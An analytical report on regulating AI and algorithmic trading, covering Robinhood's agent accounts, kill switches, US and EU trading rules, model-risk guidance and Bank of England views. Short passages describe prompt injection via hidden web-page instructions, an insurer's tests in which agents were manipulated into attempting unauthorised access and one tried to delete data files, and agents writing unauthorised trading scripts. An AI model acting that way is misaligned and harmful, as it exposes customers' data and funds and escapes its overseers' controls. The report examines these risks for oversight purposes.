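A firm needs more than one kind of stop, because the right one depends on the fault. The mildest blocks orders that increase risk but allows those that reduce it. A stronger one cancels all waiting orders except the protective ones and hands control to a person. Closing every position should be a separate decision, unless the account is small and its assets are easy to sell. If the firm can't trust its own record of holdings, all automatic trading should stop, because even an order meant to reduce risk may increase it.

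A firm should practise these steps, including at a weekend if it trades crypto. At Knight, staff had to decide how to respond while the router was adding an average of $148 million of positions a minute.

### Agents in private accounts

Private investors now let agents trade for them without a risk department to oversee the trading. Robinhood launched a service for this on 27 May 2026, and its agent accounts held about 100 million dollars in July. By the third-quarter results call on 27 October, they held more than 250 million, according to a Chinese transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The comparison site Finder cites a company figure of about 200,000 customers and more than 1.6 billion dollars of trades. On these figures, the average customer holds roughly 1,250 dollars in agent accounts and has made roughly 8,000 dollars of trades.

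Robinhood (2026) reported that agents used its tools nearly 30 million times a day. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were transacting that often, which is a different measure. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools in an early version of the service, and only one of them places orders. The others do things like fetch prices, show holdings or cancel an order, so the number of trades must be much smaller.

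Customers can connect their own agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, or use a newer one inside the Robinhood app. The permissions are as follows:

- An outside agent can read the holdings, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds.
- The agent can trade shares, options and crypto. Finder notes that it can't transfer crypto out of the account or lend it.
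- The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.
- For the in-app agent, approval of each trade is on by default, and the customer can switch it off. Approval for outside agents is still rolling out.
- Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time, according to Roberts.

The separate account is the strongest of these controls. If the customer puts in 1,000 dollars and doesn't borrow, an agent that fails completely can lose only that amount. The ban on transfers also rules out losses like those of the Grok-linked wallet and Lobstar Wilde. Neither Roberts nor Finder reports a major loss caused by an agent at Robinhood. This is only mildly reassuring, because the service is new and customers rarely publicise their losses.

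The broad read permission is harder to justify. An agent that rebalances a 1,000-dollar account rarely needs the order history of a retirement account, and an attacker who hides instructions in a web page might get the agent to reveal it. Robinhood (2026) warned at launch that data shared with an AI provider leaves Robinhood's security environment.

Human approval of each trade will probably become a weaker safeguard as agents trade more often. Robinhood plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat an instruction around the clock. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before release, allowed automations to run as often as every minute. An automation that proposed a trade on every run would ask for 390 approvals in a normal trading day, and most people would switch approval off or stop reading the requests.

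The one-tap stop also has limits. Under the test agreement, pausing the agent did not cancel orders it had already submitted. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that AI strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Neither of the company's two announcements mentions an automatic stop after a set loss. Without one, a customer who is asleep when the agent starts losing money would depend on any limits they had set beforehand.

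In Zhu and Cai's terms, an outside agent makes the decision, Robinhood handles execution, and much of the assurance falls to the customer. Robinhood states that it does not supervise or audit outside agents and that customers bear all the risk of their trades. Professionals at Knight took 45 minutes to stop a fault even with a monitoring screen, so a private investor with a phone seems unlikely to do better.

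There is still a good case for broad access. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, argues that it gives ordinary people tools that only hedge funds and banks used to have. A stronger argument is that people were already connecting agents to their accounts unofficially, and an official connection with a separate account is safer than giving an agent the password to everything. The average account is also small, and adults may lose much more than 1,250 dollars on shares they pick themselves.

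The case for tighter limits rests on the lack of public evidence that such agents beat a simple index fund, and on how easily false news changes their trades. Some customers also put in most of their savings, which an average account size doesn't show. A default stop after a loss of, say, 20% would barely inconvenience careful users, since they could change it. The same is true of a rule that an agent can see only its own account unless the customer grants more access. These two changes seem easier to defend than a ban or a low cap on deposits, which would also affect people who understand the risk.

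Limits on individual accounts don't address herding. Roberts suggests that agents could move into or out of an asset together. Robinhood offers one model, GPT-6 Luna, free until the end of the year, which gives many customers a reason to choose it. The accounts hold 250 million dollars in total, too little to have much effect on the market for large American shares, where hundreds of billions change hands every day. But if many agents bought a small company's shares at once, they could move the price, and no customer's own limits would reveal this.

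## Laws and supervisors

When Knight Capital's router malfunctioned, the firm lost money and also broke the SEC's market access rule. Since 2011, that rule has required brokers to apply limits to orders from trading programs before they reach the exchange. The European Union has applied a more detailed standard since 2018. Both cover orders whether they come from a formula, a neural network or a language model, so they apply to learned trading systems without naming them.

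### Duties that apply to any trading program

The American rule, 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. It covers their customers' orders as well as their own, so a hedge fund's policy trades within limits set by its broker. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires controls that "prevent the entry of orders that exceed appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds". Brokers must also block orders that have a clearly wrong price or size or look like duplicates. With narrow exceptions, they must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks.

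The European standard, RTS 6, applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading. EU law defines this as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. That definition covers reinforcement learning policies and language-model agents that place orders. Britain kept the standard when it left the EU.

| Duty | US market access rule | EU RTS 6 |
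|---|---|---|
| Limits | Credit or capital thresholds, price and size checks, duplicate checks | Price, value and volume limits, message limits, a cap on repeated executions |
| Testing the strategy | No explicit duty | Before first use and before every substantial update |
| Stopping | No kill switch by name | Ability to cancel all waiting orders at once |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
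| Review | At least yearly | Yearly, including a test at twice the recent peak volume |
| Named responsibility | Chief executive certifies the controls each year | A designated person authorises each deployment and substantial update |

The European cap on repeated executions switches a strategy off after a set number of runs, and it stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. The cap would have stopped the fund in the earlier example that kept buying the same 300 shares. The five-second alert would have reached Knight's staff when the unwanted position was about $12 million, but someone would still have had to act on it.

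Both rules let firms set most of the numerical limits themselves, and many firms fail to do this properly. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over limits that were too loose to be effective. One limit allowed orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded about 79,000 a day. A decade later, *Market Access Rule*, a page of examination findings from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, still lists unreasonable capital thresholds. It also describes firms that left some order types out of their price controls or let an exchange set their limits.

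Warnings are less reliable than blocks at stopping mistaken orders. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered one worth $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the rest to a selling algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had shown 711 warnings, which the trader could override without reading them all. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million. The algorithm handled the order as designed, and one trained by machine learning would probably have done the same.

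### A model that changes every month

Limits are easy to apply to learned systems, but testing requirements are harder to apply because RTS 6 assumes that a strategy stays the same between substantial updates, and it sets no numerical threshold for "substantial".

Suppose a firm retrains 40 models every trading day. If each retraining counts as a substantial update, the designated person must authorise about 10,000 updates a year and will soon be approving them without reviewing them. If retraining never counts, a model can trade for years under an authorisation given for a version the firm no longer uses.

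After each retraining, a firm could replay 1,000 stored market situations and call the update substantial if more than 5% of the orders change. But if each monthly retraining changed 4% of the orders, no update would reach the threshold, and after a year up to 39% of the orders could differ from those of the approved version. The firm therefore has to compare each new version with the last approved one. It should also authorise the retraining procedure, including the data window, the schedule and the conditions for returning to an earlier version.

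The yearly review has a similar weakness, because for a model that retrains monthly, it covers twelve versions, eleven of which have already been replaced. The review can still assess whether the limits and alarms worked, which is mainly what the American rule requires. FINRA asks brokers how they use tests of their controls to support the chief executive's certification, and whether temporary increases in credit limits expire automatically.

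### An agent that chooses its own tools

RTS 6 requires testing methods that ensure an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways. With ten tools and five steps, an agent can use its tools in 100,000 different sequences, not counting what it writes at each step. No firm can check every possibility, but it can test a sample. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 runs without a fault would show with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 1 in 10,000. At ten cents a run, this would cost $3,000, which is cheap for a trading firm. The difficulty is making the runs resemble what the agent will meet in the market and repeating them whenever the model changes.

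The kill function depends on knowing where orders come from. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. An agent that can write code might create a script to trade overnight, which would be a new algorithm that nobody authorised. An agent that can open an account on another venue could place orders the kill function doesn't reach. A firm can prevent both problems by making every order pass through one gateway and giving only that gateway the trading credentials. Existing law encourages this design, though it was written for other kinds of programs.

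A supplier can also change the agent. Under RTS 6, a firm remains fully responsible for software it buys or outsources, but it can't inspect the weights or training data of a commercial language model. If the supplier allows it, the firm can keep using a fixed version and test the next one before switching.

Besides the chief executive's certification, FINRA requires the people primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy for shares to pass an examination and register. The same rule applies to those who supervise this work day to day. If an AI agent writes the strategy, the obvious person to register is its supervisor, who may not understand the strategy.

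### Model-risk guidance for banks

Banks also face rules about models in general. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their main guidance, known as SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew a handbook for examiners, a 1997 text on credit scoring, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models.

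The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main ideas of the earlier guidance. Banks should validate a model, normally before its first use, and keep monitoring it. Experts with enough independence and authority to force changes should challenge the model. Banks should also consider aggregate risk, such as several models failing together because they share data or assumptions.

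The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and state that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The guidance does not cover hedge funds or independent trading firms.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote as "novel and rapidly evolving", but keeps other AI models in scope. It defines neither term and doesn't mention reinforcement learning, so classifying a trading policy takes some interpretation. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. An actor-critic system fits this definition because its critic estimates future reward. A policy without a critic is a less clear case because it produces a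 trade instead of an estimate.

The word "agentic" causes more trouble because reinforcement learning researchers call almost any policy an agent, so a literal reader could exclude every policy trained this way. Regulators probably mean something narrower. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes agentic AI as systems that plan, reason and carry out complex goals involving several tasks. On that reading, a language-model agent would be out of scope even if its developer had trained it by reinforcement learning, but the policy that Gort and colleagues trained to turn 81 numbers into trades in ten coins would be in scope if a bank used it.

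The result is odd because the more unpredictable system gets less guidance. It also leaves some systems only partly covered. In the illustrative currency dealer that FMSB described, the price forecaster would be in scope, but the language model that supplies its sentiment signal would not. A bank would still have to examine that signal to validate the forecaster properly.

Although the footnote excludes these tools from the guidance, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads it as leaving them under the general risk-management expectations for banks. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now work out for themselves how to treat agents. The agencies promised a request for information on AI "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the economic consultancy CRA,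 still described it as planned.

British supervisors, by contrast, wrote their 2023 principles for banks' models to apply to any technology but deliberately included factors relevant to AI, as Breeden (2026) explains in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee. They have since discussed overfitting, independent validation and monitoring with the chief risk officers of large firms.

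### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act does little to regulate trading. A learned trading system meets the Act's broad definition of an AI system, but the heavy requirements for testing, record-keeping and human oversight apply to uses on a high-risk list. In finance, that list covers assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance. It does not cover trading, regardless of the sums involved. The Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the EU left trading to its financial rules.

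The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for suppliers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A trading firm that uses such a model benefits indirectly from the documentation its supplier must provide. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone those for the listed uses until 2 December 2027, which does not affect systems that only trade.

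### Crypto venues and traders

The EU regulates crypto venues more than the programs that trade on them. Its crypto regulation, MiCA, has applied to exchanges and other service providers since 30 December 2024, and the last transitional exemptions ended on 1 July 2026. A trading platform must have enough capacity for peak volumes, reject clearly erroneous orders and test its systems. Its operator may not trade on it for their own account, which removes one motive for the wash trading described earlier. MiCA also bans insider dealing and market manipulation by anyone, however they trade.

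Under RTS 6, an investment firm whose policy trades shares must test it, cap repeated executions and have a kill function. MiCA has no equivalent rules for traders, so those specific duties don't apply if the same policy trades Bitcoin itself on a spot exchange.

By contrast, EU law generally treats crypto derivatives such as perpetual futures as financial instruments, so RTS 6 applies to them. A perpetual sold to private customers can also count as a contract for difference. The rules then limit leverage on crypto to twofold and require the provider to close positions when the account falls to half the required margin. At that limit, a buyer puts down 5,000 dollars for a 10,000-dollar position and loses the position if the price falls 25%. With tenfold leverage, a fall of 9.5% was enough.

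In the United States, the market access rule covers securities, so it doesn't apply to spot Bitcoin. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, including crypto futures on the exchanges it supervises. In spot markets, it has traditionally been able to pursue fraud and manipulation but not to write general rules for exchanges. In July 2025, the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill that would extend the CFTC's powers. Britain's full regime for crypto firms is due in October 2027.

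Much of this does not apply to decentralised venues. MiCA's preamble excludes fully decentralised services that have no intermediary, although there is little agreement on which services those are. Without an operator, nobody has a duty to reject an erroneous order, halt trading or cancel a trade. A liquidity pool will execute a faulty trading policy's order at any price the order allows.

American courts have heard cases involving some of these venues, with mixed results. In 2023 the CFTC won a default judgment against Ooki DAO, a group that ran a trading protocol through votes by token holders. In 2024 a jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg of taking about $110 million from Mango Markets, a decentralised venue, by driving up the price of a token. A judge threw out the verdict in 2025, partly because Mango had no rules against what he did, so prosecutors had not shown that he made a false statement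 to it. A case over a learned policy that found the same trade by trial and error would raise the same problem, as well as the question of intent.

### Questions to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, less than a month after Robinhood opened its accounts to agents, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins about agents that trade for retail investors. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that their letter contained 13 questions. The members asked when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether brokers can avoid their usual duties by describing agents as third-party tools. They also raised the risk of herding.

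The registration question is the most important of these. A person paid to choose trades for strangers normally has to register as an adviser and act in the clients' interest. An agent does something similar, but the AI company can reasonably argue that it only supplied software, the broker that it only executed orders, and the customer that the agent chose the trade.

The lawmakers also urged the SEC to return to its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest created by such technology. Atkins had until 31 July to answer, and there appears to be no published reply. The letter has no legal force, and its signatories were in the minority party.

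### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted from 10 June to 22 July on 12 practices for using AI, including practices on data, testing, human oversight and outside suppliers. The draft states that the practices are options to choose from and do not set an international standard.

GFMA (2026), a trade association for banks and other large market firms, welcomed that approach. It asked the FSB to stay neutral about technology and warned against turning the FSB's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. It also welcomed the point that not adopting AI can be a risk, for example because a firm detects less fraud without it.

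The final version of 15 October was stricter on agents. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The FSB now warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", which is an improvement because a supervisor who thinks of an agent as a junior colleague may expect it to ask when an instruction makes no sense.

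One of the FSB's cases supports the change. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. The practices remain voluntary. A trigger based only on order size would miss repeated small purchases.

### Breeden's speech

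At a conference of central bankers in Sintra on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England asked whether rules that don't depend on the technology would remain sufficient. Three months earlier, she had defended such rules in a letter to Parliament, while keeping them under review.

Breeden said the length of software tasks that AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four in 2024, and she thought the pace might have increased again. AI had also moved from producing content on request to carrying out chains of actions. She expected this to make finance faster and more autonomous, at a rate that would depend on AI's capability, the supply of computing power, adoption and funding.

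Her most immediate worry was cyberattacks, followed by trading. She thought the danger of herding would be greatest if agents' objectives had drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. Supervisors therefore had to ask both whether each firm used its models well and whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain the models' behaviour.

Breeden then applied the same reasoning to payments, where customers must be able to authorise an agent securely and somebody must bear the loss from a mistaken purchase. She concluded from both cases that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She said that relying on a person to approve every action was unlikely to be realistic and that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be needed, but she proposed no specific rule.

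She named three questions that the Bank's simulations with the BIS and the Bundesbank could explore: whether markets with many agents are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need new emergency stops. Few firms would add public policy goals to a reward function unless a rule made all of them do it. In the earlier example of ten leveraged funds, the market fell much less when half of them did not sell, but a single fund that does not sell takes most of the risk itself and shares the benefit with everyone.

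The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November (2026) warns that recent incidents show how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of agents, and that shared technologies and providers are making the financial system more interconnected. According to Business Quarter, the Bank's policy committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, and wants safeguards to increase as agents gain authority.

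Among firms that answered the full October survey by the Bank and the FCA, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all financial services, so they are weak evidence about trading in particular.

### Halting a whole market

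Breeden said the simulations could examine guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* makes the idea sound more advanced than it was.

Many stock markets already have price-based trading halts. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. All three apply whether people or programs caused the fall. The 7% halt was triggered on four days in March 2020.

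A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it doesn't remove the reason for selling. If the ten funds' asset had been the whole index, their forced sales in the thin market would have triggered the 7% halt in the third round. The funds would still have had too much debt when trading resumed. The pause would have helped only if new buyers had come in or lenders had relaxed their terms.

A badly designed circuit breaker can make a fall worse. China introduced one in January 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market early after a 7% move. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and regulators suspended it that night. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before trading halted. A learned policy could learn to sell early in the same way from any data that include a halt.

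Stopping only AI agents would be more precise in principle, but regulators would have to identify them within seconds. EU trading venues already record a code for the algorithm behind an order, but that code doesn't show whether programs at 40 firms all rely on the same language model. Such a halt would also remove the agents that were buying, and in the flash crash of 2010 prices fell further when automated buyers left together. Crypto has no market-wide halt, and a decentralised venue may have nobody who could impose one.

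### Should AI have its own rules?

One argument for technology-neutral rules is that existing law was enough to punish Knight, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup, which all failed at basic controls. None of these cases depended on how a model had learned. When the FCA reviewed algorithmic trading controls in 2025, it again found ordinary weaknesses, such as incomplete testing records and compliance staff without enough technical knowledge. A new rule for AI would not have fixed these weaknesses, and might have drawn attention away from them.

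Technology-neutral rules also stay workable for longer. The American model-risk guidance defines its scope by technology but leaves one word undefined, so banks have to guess which systems it covers. In 2015 the CFTC proposed a detailed set of rules, Regulation AT, that would have required many automated traders to register and keep their source code available to the government. Firms objected strongly to the source-code requirement, which would have revealed little about a learned policy anyway. The agency withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted short principles for exchanges instead.

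Supporters of AI-specific rules can accept all of this and still point to gaps in the current rules. Rules that apply to each firm separately can't prevent a crash in which every firm obeys them, as the ten funds did. The company that trains a widely used model may not be covered, because the rules apply to brokers, banks and investment firms. Testing before deployment relies on the program staying the same afterward, which is already not the case at firms that retrain every night. The lack of a major enforcement case about a learned policy is weak evidence of safety, because agents with real authority are new and investigators can rarely tell from orders alone how a program chose them.

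The evidence favours technology-neutral rules for controls inside a firm. The gaps in these controls are narrow, and regulators could close them without mentioning AI. They could require firms to retest a system whenever its behaviour changes by more than a stated amount, whether a programmer, a training run or a supplier caused the change. They could also require firms to keep the exact version of the system that produced each order, which would help any later investigation.

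Neutral rules written for individual firms are harder to apply to shared models, but that doesn't necessarily call for an AI law. Britain can designate outside suppliers as critical to the financial system and supervise them directly, whatever they sell. MPs asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In an April letter, Breeden reported that the government had not yet designated any suppliers. Designation would let supervisors examine how a supplier prevents outages and attacks. They would still need to ask trading firms which models they use, and for which decisions, to find out how many firms might sell at the same moment.
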